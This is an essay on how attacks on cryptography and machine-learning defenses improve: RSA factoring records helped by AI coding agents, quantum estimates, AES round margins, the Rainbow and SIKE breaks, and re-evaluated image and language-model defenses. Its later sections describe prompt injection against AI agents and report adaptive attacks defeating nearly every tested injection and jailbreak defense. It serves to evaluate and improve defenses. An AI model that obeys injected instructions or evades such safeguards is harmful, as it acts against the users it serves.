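Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted one of the factors of RSA-260 on September 3 with almost no explanation. Hall reported the next day that Lu had apparently used no AI. Lu published a technical account on September 9, which kjfriedo summarized in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the number field sieve and CADO-NFS, the open-source program that had factored RSA-250, but ran the heavy steps on GPUs instead of ordinary processors. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the parameters and organize the runs.

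The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days: 3,813 for sieving, 643 for polynomial selection and 467 for linear algebra. The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the resulting matrix had 656 million rows. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000 and estimated that his software made sieving roughly ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice. The main computation lasted about two weeks.

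*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the next record on September 19. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. It used 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu needed, though the two teams' GPUs may have differed. The formula for the number field sieve predicts that the second number would take 2.6 times as much work as the first, so the second record needed more machines but little or no improvement in method.

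Neither record used new mathematics, and most of the improvement came from better software. If RSA-260 is three times as hard as RSA-250, the older software would have needed about 8,100 core-years for it, so each of Lu's GPUs replaced roughly 600 of the 2020 team's reference processor cores. Lu ran on spare capacity that Cognition could not use for anything else, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis also used idle GPUs. This made the records affordable for single engineers, but an attacker who had to rent the machines would still face a cost of $414,000 for Lu's computation.

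The idea of using GPUs also dated back to at least April 2020, when a reader commented under Schneier's post that CADO-NFS looked suitable for them. Adapting the software took skilled labor, and coding agents made that labor cheaper. The improvement was drift, since the kind of attack was decades old, but six years of drift arrived in one month. In August 2026, the public records still showed no movement since early 2020. The tenfold saving in sieving is worth 3.3 bits. Lenstra and Verheul's rate allows 4.4 bits for better methods over the same six and a half years, so a defender who used it already had enough margin.

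The change matters most for 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. By the same formula, they are about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896. At Lu's price per GPU-day, factoring one key would cost around $28 million, not counting the extra memory the linear algebra would need. According to Ivezic, Weis concluded that such keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with data-center GPU fleets.

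Mathematical improvements followed. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack on RSA used without the usual message padding. The attack was within a government's reach but not yet very practical. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor keys of that length (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

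A larger theoretical advance has so far done RSA users no harm. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proved that a program using no random choices can factor any N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best earlier bound was about N^(1/5). But the number field sieve already runs that fast in practice, although nobody has proved that it always does, and the new proof includes no practical estimate for 2,048-bit keys. In late November, rumors also spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's result was theoretical and did not concern RSA.

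### Quantum computers: drift in an attack nobody can run

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. Such a machine stores information in qubits, which are prone to errors, so it needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. Engineers can estimate how large the machine would have to be without building it, and their estimates have changed over time.

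In 2012 the usual estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered it to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. Gidney's 2025 paper *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* lowered the estimate to less than one million, with a running time of less than a week. The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same hardware, with one error per thousand operations. The savings came from arithmetic that needs fewer qubits at a time and from denser storage of idle qubits. A February 2026 estimate from the startup Iceberg Quantum went below 100,000 by using a different family of error-correcting codes, which require connections between distant qubits.

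From 2012 to 2025 the estimated number of qubits needed fell by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits. That is about three-quarters of a bit per year, close to the combined rate at which Lenstra and Verheul expected computing power and budgets to grow. Measured in qubit-hours, however, the 2019 and 2025 estimates are nearly the same, since 20 million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours and one million qubits for a week is 168 million. Gidney made the machine smaller by running it longer, which is a gain if size is what stops people from building it. Gupta and Rana (2026) point out in *GAUGE* that any figure for bits of security depends on how one weights an attacker's time, memory and quantum resources.

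Existing hardware falls far short of these figures. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on a real machine. The estimates can therefore keep falling for years without anyone breaking an RSA user's key, and the first machine large enough would then break every common key length at about the same time. Longer keys offer little protection, because going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits adds only about three bits of work for Shor's algorithm, compared with about 40 for the number field sieve. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length.

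NIST plans to replace RSA, deprecating 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and disallowing RSA altogether after 2035. Those dates may be too late for encryption, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. A message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for 15 years needs encryption that will hold until 2041.

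## AES, Rainbow and SIKE: design margins that held and that failed

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that attacks on a well-designed symmetric cipher would become easier only as computers improved. That has been nearly true of AES, which NIST selected in 2000. Rainbow and SIKE, two public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers, did much worse. Both had reached the later rounds of a NIST competition when researchers broke them in 2022, Rainbow on a laptop and SIKE on a single processor core.

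### Rounds as a measure of margin

AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks and puts each block through a series of nearly identical rounds. A round replaces every byte using a fixed table, mixes the bytes and adds material derived from the key. After one or two rounds, the output still contains patterns that reveal the key. More rounds hide the patterns better but make the cipher slower. There are 10 rounds in AES-128 (the version with a 128-bit key), 12 in AES-192 and 14 in AES-256.

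When cryptanalysts cannot break a full cipher, they attack versions with fewer rounds. Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto* describes the security margin as the difference between the number of rounds specified and the number known to be insufficient. NIST compared the AES finalists this way. Its 2000 report on the selection listed attacks on six or seven of the ten rounds of Rijndael, the design that became AES-128. The seven-round attack needed nearly every possible block encrypted under the victim's key. The best attack on Serpent, another finalist, covered nine of 32 rounds. NIST rated Serpent's margin high and Rijndael's adequate, but chose Rijndael partly because it ran well on many kinds of hardware.

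The table shows how many steps the fastest attacks took, mostly as given in the paper and in Aumasson's conference slides.

| Rounds of AES attacked | 1998 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^45 | 2^35 | 2^16.5 |
| 6 | 2^72 | 2^44 | 2^44 |
| 7 | none | needed nearly all blocks | 2^99 |
| 10 (full AES-128) | none | none | 2^126.2 |

Over two decades, the work needed to attack five rounds of AES fell by 28 bits, but this did not help anyone attack full AES. Attacking seven rounds takes 55 bits more work than attacking six. It also requires 2^97 blocks chosen by the attacker and 2^100 bytes of storage, roughly 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016.

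The figure for the full cipher comes from the biclique attack, which Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published in 2011. The attack sorts the possible keys into groups and reuses the calculations that keys in a group share, so testing each key takes less computation than a full encryption. This makes it about 3.5 times faster than trying every key, a saving of 1.8 bits. Aumasson thinks the attack would take more resources than brute force in practice, partly because it needs 2^88 blocks of data. Counted strictly in rounds, the attack cut the margin of AES-128 from three to zero, but it reduced security by less than two bits. A margin counted in rounds therefore means little unless we also know how much computation and data the attack needs.

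Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a better attack on a shortened AES, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model removed a guessing step from an existing seven-round attack and made it 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data and reaches only seven rounds, the same number that attacks reached in 2000.

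### The case for fewer rounds

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE2, argues that ciphers like AES have more rounds than they need. Designers start with a generous number because a broken submission drops out of the competition, and nobody lowers it after years of analysis show it to be too high. The designers of SHA-3 went from 18 rounds to 24 after the publication of an attack on 18 rounds that would have taken an infeasible 2^1024 steps. By November 2025, practical attacks had reached five of the 24 rounds.

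Aumasson accepts that computing gets cheaper and that cryptanalysts refine existing attacks. But large improvements, he writes, come from new kinds of attack, and he expects these to become rare and attacks to level off once a symmetric design has been seriously analyzed. He also counts most attacks on reduced-round ciphers in the design's favor, because they show that capable people tried to break the full cipher and failed.

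He also argues that differences between very large numbers have no practical meaning, because an attack of 2^100 steps is as impossible as one of 2^128. He imagines ten billion processors, each testing ten billion keys a second, and says they would need over 12,000 years for 2^80 tests. The correct figure is about 12,000 seconds. The same machines would take 400 years for 2^100 tests, so his argument holds at 100 bits, but the safety margin below that is smaller than he suggests.

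Aumasson proposed these reductions:

| Primitive | Rounds in use | Rounds proposed | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1× |
| AES-192 | 12 | 10 | 1.2× |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3× |
| BLAKE2b (hash function) | 12 | 8 | 1.5× |
| BLAKE2s (hash function) | 10 | 7 | 1.4× |
| ChaCha (cipher) | 20 | 8 | 2.5× |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 24 | 10 | 2.4× |

*Too Much Crypto* quotes Schneier arguing the opposite in 2009, that AES should have more rounds. Researchers had just found attacks on the full AES-192 and AES-256 that work if the victim encrypts data under several keys related in a particular way, which sound software doesn't do. Schneier's rule was to give a cipher two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break, and he suggested 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256. The rule gives 14 to 21 rounds for AES-128, based on an attack that breaks seven.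 Neither side can derive its number from theory, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calls it an open secret that there is no rigorous way to choose the number of rounds.

In *6 years after too much crypto* (2025), Aumasson checked his proposals and judged that all had held up. Nobody had published an attack on eight-round ChaCha, and he saw no meaningful progress in attacking AES, BLAKE2 or SHA-3. He also reported that Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds too risky.

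The figures for ChaCha give Bernstein's caution some support. Between 2008 and 2016, the work needed to attack seven rounds fell by ten bits, from 2^248 to 2^238. At that rate it would have fallen about 11 more bits by 2025, but it fell 90, to 2^148, which does not look like a plateau. Aumasson points out that the newer attack is still impossible to run because it needs about 2^126 blocks of data. However, it reaches within one round of the eight he proposed. The 20-round standard gave its users 12 rounds more than his proposal.

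Whether that reserve is worth keeping depends on how much it slows encryption. *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that GPT 5.5 drafted and Aumasson edited, likens excessive rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. For AES the slowdown is small, and Aumasson now says that removing one round would bring no meaningful gain because modern processors already run AES so fast. He expects the standards to stay as they are and recommends the versions with fewer rounds where speed matters more, such as in blockchains.

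Attacks may also have appeared to level off partly because few people were still looking for better ones. On December 2, 2026, Meta reported results on AEGIS-128L, a fast cipher built from the AES round. Over several weeks, AI models working with Meta's researchers had extended a statistical test of a weakened version from two rounds to four, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026). The new test took 65,536 encryptions, while the earlier one had used every permitted input. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

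Aumasson limits his argument to symmetric primitives and accepts that more elaborate constructions can fail spectacularly. Public-key schemes carry an extra risk because the public key is mathematically related to the secret one. An attacker may find a shortcut that exploits this relation, and the design's earlier record is then a poor guide to its security.

### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. It added a second layer to an older scheme, Oil and Vinegar, which seemed to make smaller keys and signatures safe. Cryptanalysts found several attacks in the next three years and then no new ones for over a decade. In early 2022, when Rainbow was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition, Beullens recovered a secret key in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*.

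In the version of Rainbow that was broken, the public key is a list of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. The signer knows a hidden set of inputs that makes solutions easy to find. To find one member of that set, the attacker picks a random vector and uses it to derive extra linear equations, which shrink the problem to 63 equations in 31 unknowns. About one vector in 15 leads to a member of the hidden set, and the attacker can then quickly recover the rest of the key.

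Each try took three hours and 32 minutes on an eight-core laptop, so the average attack would take 53 hours. Ding's team had already moved to slightly larger parameters for the final round. Those are about 2^8 times harder to break, so an attack would take a year and a half on the same laptop, or less than a week on a hundred such laptops.

Rainbow's users had a warning in 2020, when Beullens published attacks in *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* that put every version below NIST's requirements. The Rainbow team argued that its parameters were still adequate. The next table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of elementary logic operations in the best attack on the final-round versions. NIST's level 1 means at least as hard to break as AES-128, level 3 as AES-192 and level 5 as AES-256. The figures for before 2020 are calculated from the reductions that Beullens reported.

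| Level | NIST's requirement | Before 2020 | After the 2020 attacks | After the 2022 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 147 | 127 | 69 |
| 3 | 207 | 217 | 177 | 157 |
| 5 | 272 | 281 | 226 | 206 |

At level 1, Rainbow started with a margin of four bits. The first set of attacks removed 20 bits of security, and the second removed another 58. Most of this progress came after NIST's competition gave cryptanalysts a reason to return to the scheme. Rainbow had looked stable because no new attacks appeared in the 12 years before 2020, but a long period without new attacks is better evidence of security when people have spent it looking for them.

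### SIKE: an hour on one core

SIKE is a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. It is a version of SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. By 2021 its supporters could cite its record of withstanding attacks, and the cryptographer Craig Costello published *The case for SIKE*, subtitled "a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem". NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on July 5, 2022. On July 30 a user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted *Key recovery attack on SIDH* to NIST's discussion forum, reporting a new paper that broke SIKE.

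In SIDH, each party starts from a public elliptic curve, follows a secret map called an isogeny to another curve, and publishes that curve. Finding the map from the two curves alone appears to be hard. But to arrive at a shared secret, the parties must also publish where their maps send certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points and a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to check guesses about small parts of the map, which let them recover it piece by piece.

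Onuki's *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* (小貫, 2022) lists the running times of Castryck and Decru's first program. The other figures in the table are rough estimates for the best earlier general attack, whose number of steps was about the fourth root of the prime that sets the scheme's size.

| Version | NIST level | Steps for the earlier attack | Time for the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 2^108 | 62 minutes |
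| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2^126 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 2^152 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 2^188 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, took under five minutes on a single core to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Castryck and Decru (2023) had cut the time to break SIKEp434 from an hour to about ten minutes by the conference version of their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

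There were warnings before SIKE was broken, but defenders could not have used them to calculate how much to lower their estimate of its strength. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra points SIDH publishes could speed up attacks on some of its variants, and a larger team extended this work in 2021. Castryck and Decru's slides list that attack as one on "unbalanced parameters", which SIKE did not use. In 2019, Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny presented *How to not break SIDH* at a conference for failed approaches. By Aumasson's reasoning about symmetric ciphers, their failure would have counted in SIDH's favor. In 2022, Martindale was developing a related attack with Luciano Maino when Castryck and Decru posted theirs. Castryck and Decru's attack worked because of the extra information that SIDH publishes. Onuki notes that the underlying problem of finding a map from the two curves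 alone remained unbroken.

### What larger parameters would have bought

Moving from SIKE's smallest version to its largest added 79 bits of work under the earlier attack. Under the new attack, the same change added only a little over four bits, making the attack take 20 times longer. Anyone who had chosen the largest version to be cautious gained about 20 hours, and no practical size would have made SIKE secure.

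A Rainbow user who needed only level 1 security but chose the level 3 parameters would still have 157 bits today, more than the 143 required. That choice meant an initial margin of 74 bits, with public keys 4.4 times as large and signatures 2.5 times as large. Few designers would accept those sizes without knowing that an attack was coming. Beullens saw little reason to accept them afterwards either, since the enlarged Rainbow would be less efficient than the simpler Oil and Vinegar scheme it came from.

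The 2026 speedup against AES and most of the earlier gains were drift, and the cipher's remaining rounds absorbed them. A numerical margin works much less well against a jump, which can change how the computation an attack needs grows with key size. The defender calculated the margin in bits from the old attack, and each of those bits may add almost no protection against the new one.

Gupta and Rana express this with two margins. The attack margin is the gap between a scheme's claimed strength and the best known attack. The evidential margin is the gap between its claimed strength and its proved strength. For nearly every scheme in use, including AES, almost none of the claimed strength has been proved. Confidence in AES therefore rests on how many capable people have attacked it since 1998, and SIKE had received much less scrutiny of this kind.

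### How often new designs fail

Rainbow and SIKE were among many submissions broken in NIST's competition, which began in late 2017 with 69 submissions. By 2023, researchers had broken 48 percent of them, according to Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). They had broken 25 percent of the 48 submissions that were still unbroken when the first round ended after about a year, and 36 percent of the 28 that NIST picked for the second round.

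Twenty-one schemes failed in the first year or so, and 12 more failed in the slightly less than five years that followed. This suggests that new public-key designs fail at a rate of around 6 percent per year once they have survived a year of open attack. The estimate is rough because the submissions varied greatly in quality, many shared the same mathematical ideas, and not every break was as complete as SIKE's. The designs were also not all new; Rainbow was 12 years old when the competition started.

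The schemes that NIST's experts chose failed more often than first-round survivors in general. One likely explanation is that cryptanalysts concentrated on the schemes that might become standards. If so, some of the other submissions may be unbroken because they received less attention, and the failure rate under equal scrutiny would be higher than 6 percent.

AI may now be increasing the scrutiny. Alongside its AES result, Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme that remains a candidate in a later NIST selection. Claude found a previously unnoticed symmetry in the scheme's mathematical structure. SC Media reports that the resulting attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model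 took 60 hours to halve HAWK's key strength, and that each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000. If searches like this cost so little, weaknesses in new designs may be found sooner than they were between 2017 and 2023.

### Combining schemes

Cryptographers can't convert a 6 percent annual chance of collapse into a sensible number of extra bits, so they use two schemes at once. In a hybrid key exchange, the two parties run both schemes and hash the two secrets together to produce the key. An attacker who can break only one scheme learns only one of the secrets and still can't compute the key. For signatures, the recipient accepts a message only if both signatures are valid.

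The combined schemes should rest on different assumptions. A common pair is X25519, an established elliptic-curve key exchange, and ML-KEM-768, which NIST standardized in 2024 and whose security depends on lattice problems. A large quantum computer would break X25519 but, as far as anyone knows, not ML-KEM. If a mathematical advance against lattices broke ML-KEM, X25519 would still be secure. Two lattice schemes would offer much less protection, since the same advance could break both.

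Gupta and Rana estimate that using this pair makes a combined break twenty times less likely and adds 2.3 kilobytes to each connection. That estimate assumes a 5 percent chance that the second scheme is broken if the first one is. Anything that affects both schemes, such as a bug in the software that combines them, would raise that chance. The benefit will disappear once someone has a large quantum computer, because it could break X25519 and leave ML-KEM as the only protection.

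Combining two schemes in a hybrid gives almost no protection against drift, the gradual improvement of attacks. Breaking two 128-bit schemes takes 2^128 steps for each, or 2^129 in total, so the second scheme adds only one bit of security. Each scheme therefore still needs its own numerical margin.

The 2022 attack on SIKE showed the value of combining a new key exchange with an established one. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live web connections in 2019, they always combined it with X25519. Someone who recorded those connections could use the attack to break the SIKE half, but would still have to break X25519 to read them.

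## Published machine-learning defenses attacked again by other researchers

NIST's competition exposed Rainbow and SIKE to years of attack by outsiders. A machine-learning defense usually starts with much less testing. Its inventors attack it themselves and publish a paper reporting how well it held. When other researchers attack it again, some of the difference between the two results may come from a weak first test and some from attacks that improved afterwards. Defenders can use only the part due to improved attacks to estimate how quickly a well-tested defense will weaken.

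### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2020

The longest record concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The most common test uses small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 3 percent of its range.

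Some early defenses tried to detect altered pictures instead of labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the detectors they examined. Six did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew about it, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attack aimed at that detector succeeded every time and had to change the digits only about 10 percent more.

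A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defenses from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. These were the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Six defenses failed completely and one failed partly. The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures.

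In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the inventors of nearly all recent defenses had tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr's team attacked 13 defenses, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They had expected one defense to hold because its inventors seemed to have done everything right, but their attack reduced one version's robust accuracy from 55 to 37 percent.

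Together, the three papers cover 32 defenses, 30 of which lost much or all of their claimed strength. None of the teams chose a defense because they had already found it broken, so the high number of failures does not come from leaving out defenses that held up.

### How far the claims fell

A "broken" defense may have lost some or all of its accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured the losses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that they did not adjust to any particular defense. They ran it on 49 models from recent papers, not counting defenses that use randomness. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table gives examples from several re-evaluations. Some rows use different images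 and permit different changes to them, so the figures are not all directly comparable.

| Defense | Inventors' robust accuracy | After re-testing | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
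| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5% | 59.5% | Croce and Hein |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Of the 25 models that Croce and Hein evaluated on the most common CIFAR-10 test, 16 lost less than six points and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. The mean loss was 11.5 points, but almost none of the models lost close to that amount. A defender who subtracted the mean from every claimed result would take too much off the sound claims and far too little off the others.

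Most of the models that lost little used adversarial training. One defense fell from 31.4 percent to zero without it, but only from 55.0 to 43.5 percent with it. However, five models trained with variants of adversarial training lost 23 to 40 points. A high published figure was itself a warning sign, since four of the five highest among the 25 models came from models trained with these variants. Weak tests produce high scores, so weakly tested models tend to rank near the top.

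Later results suggest that claims about defenses became much more reliable once everyone used a strong test. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on each model and also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. It covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For the four models ranked 12th to 15th, the two figures differ by at most 0.06 percentage points. The oldest of these, from October 2020, has an accuracy of 65.88 percent under AutoAttack and 65.87 percent under the strongest known attack, which the model's own developers ran.

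That stability has limits, because the benchmark, created by Hein and others, accepts only certain kinds of model, and the best-known figure changes only if somebody tries to lower it. The protection is also narrow. In *Attacking Machine Learning*, Carlini told a security conference that adversarial training required small images, resisted only tiny changes, made training 10 to 50 times slower, and even then worked only half the time.

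### Twelve language model defenses in 2025

Research on language models repeated the early history of image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complained that developers had gone back to testing new defenses against fixed lists of old attacks. Most of the 12 defenses they attacked were designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent that reads it act against its user.

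Three of the defenses added wording to the model's instructions, three trained the model to resist attacks, four filtered text with a separate classifier, and two relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The table covers the seven that the team tested on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo. The last column counts the queries before the first success and leaves out scenarios where the adaptive attack failed.

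| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (wording) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (wording) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
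| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, which the adaptive attack raised to 96 percent. The attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which also rely on training, and in 98 percent of cases against RPO, which adds protective wording. Data Sentinel uses a hidden check to spot injected text. Its developers reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attackers could make the model do a different task about as accurately as it would without the defense.

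A low success rate for the fixed attack is almost no evidence that a defense works. The fixed attack succeeded 0 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time.

PIGuard raised the median query count from 13 to 46, a gain of roughly 1.8 bits, and the two wording defenses added about a tenth of a bit. These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the scenarios that the attack never solved, but a defender would need far more bits to have a safety margin. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

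Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. People as a group succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated attack tried. The automated attack succeeded on 69 percent of them within 800 queries, and the best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75 percent.

Most individual submissions failed, even though the group as a whole succeeded in every case. The success rate per submission ranged from about zero to 44 percent, depending on the defense and the model. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash, roughly one submission in 330 worked, so a tester who had read 100 of them would probably have judged the defense sound. These rates are a poor way to compare defenses because the mix of skilled and unskilled participants is unknown. In several cases the rate was higher with a defense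 than without one.

### What the 12 results leave open

The team gave its attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defense would fail, and did not try to measure how hard each was to break. It also warned against comparing the defenses, since it tested many of them on different tasks. It tested only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, so the paper contains much less evidence about jailbreaks than a reader might expect from its headline number.

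The count would not have been 12 out of 12 if Nasr and colleagues had included designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as a system called CaMeL. Hidden instructions cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. However, these designs work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful.

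The team tested the defenses one at a time, whereas commercial systems stack several layers and also ban accounts. The evidence that stacking helps is weaker here than for hybrid encryption. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combinations of weak image defenses were not much more resilient than the individual defenses, and that images altered to beat one defense often beat others. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training was weaker with thermometer encoding added. Nasr and colleagues write that stacked filters did not stop their attacks either.

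*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that combined defenses would do better if each part relied on a different kind of signal, so that an attacker had to evade several unrelated checks at once. Hybrid encryption has to meet the same condition. The condition is hard to verify for language models, because two classifiers that learned from similar examples may miss the same attacks.

### Re-evaluations in 2026

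New defenses have continued to fail against stronger attacks. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and its developers reported an attack success rate of 0 percent in some settings, including against an attack modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger adaptive attack. It succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average across five configurations of the detector, and up to 53.4 percent against a single configuration. It succeeded 30.7 percent of the time against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's answer.

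Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement. Their own best attack on it succeeded 7 percent of the time and needed 13 times as much computation, or 3.7 bits more. That is a better result than JBShield's, and they tested with full knowledge of the defense. But every defense in this record began with a low attack success rate measured by its own inventors, so the 7 percent will mean more once other researchers have tried to break the replacement.

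Defenses that do not depend on a model's judgment have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine model configurations, changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an output filter written in ordinary program code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the rule of three would put their success rate below 0.02 percent, but they were not, because the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

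*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, which applies rules to an agent's actions from outside the model, also survived adaptive attacks. In a preliminary test with a sample of only three, attack success was 4.2 percent before the attackers adapted and 2.6 percent afterwards. An attacker who adapts can always go back to the original attack, so the lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack was not very strong or that the difference is noise.

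The defenses that held up relied on conditions a program can check exactly, such as whether an answer contains a known secret, whether an agent may send an email, or whether an attacker's changes to an image stay within a fixed limit on each color value. No program can check as exactly whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so developers who want to stop jailbreaks still depend on trained models and classifiers, which have the worst record when re-tested.

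### Weak tests and better attacks

Weak testing and later improvements in attacks can both cause the gap. They can be separated by asking whether a defense's inventors could have run the successful attack when they published. For most image defenses, they could have. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they studied with attacks built from well-known tools, and concluded that the problem was how people tested. Athalye and colleagues developed new techniques, so their results partly reflect better attacks. But they published in February 2018, before the conference where the defenses were to be presented, so attacks in general had almost no time to improve.

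Sometimes a defense's inventors should have seen from their own results that their tests were weak. For thermometer encoding, an attack they prepared on a different model cut accuracy to 67 percent, but their attack with full access to the defended model cut it only to 80 percent. Full access can only help an attacker, so the second attack must have been weak.

Standard adversarial training gives an estimate of real progress in attacks, because several teams tested it carefully. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy under attack below the published 47 percent. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered it by three points, to 44 percent. Over the same period, re-testing lowered the accuracy of many weakly tested defenses by 30 points or more. This evidence suggests that most of the gap between published and re-tested accuracy for image defenses comes from weak original testing, and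 only a little from progress in attacks.

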